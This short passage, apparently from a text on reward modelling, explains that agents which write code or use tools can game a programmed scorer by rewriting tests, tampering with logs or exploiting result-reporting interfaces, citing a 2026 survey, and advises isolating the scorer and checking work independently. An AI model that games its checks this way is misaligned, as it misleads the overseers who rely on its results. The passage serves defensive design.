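These checks are for errors in a learned reward, but agents that write code or use tools can also interfere with a programmed scorer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists rewriting tests, tampering with logs and exploiting the interfaces that report results. In these cases the reward model may have made no mistake, or there may be no reward model. More comparisons would not repair the scorer, so the designer has to keep it where the agent can't change it and check the work without relying on the scorer's output.
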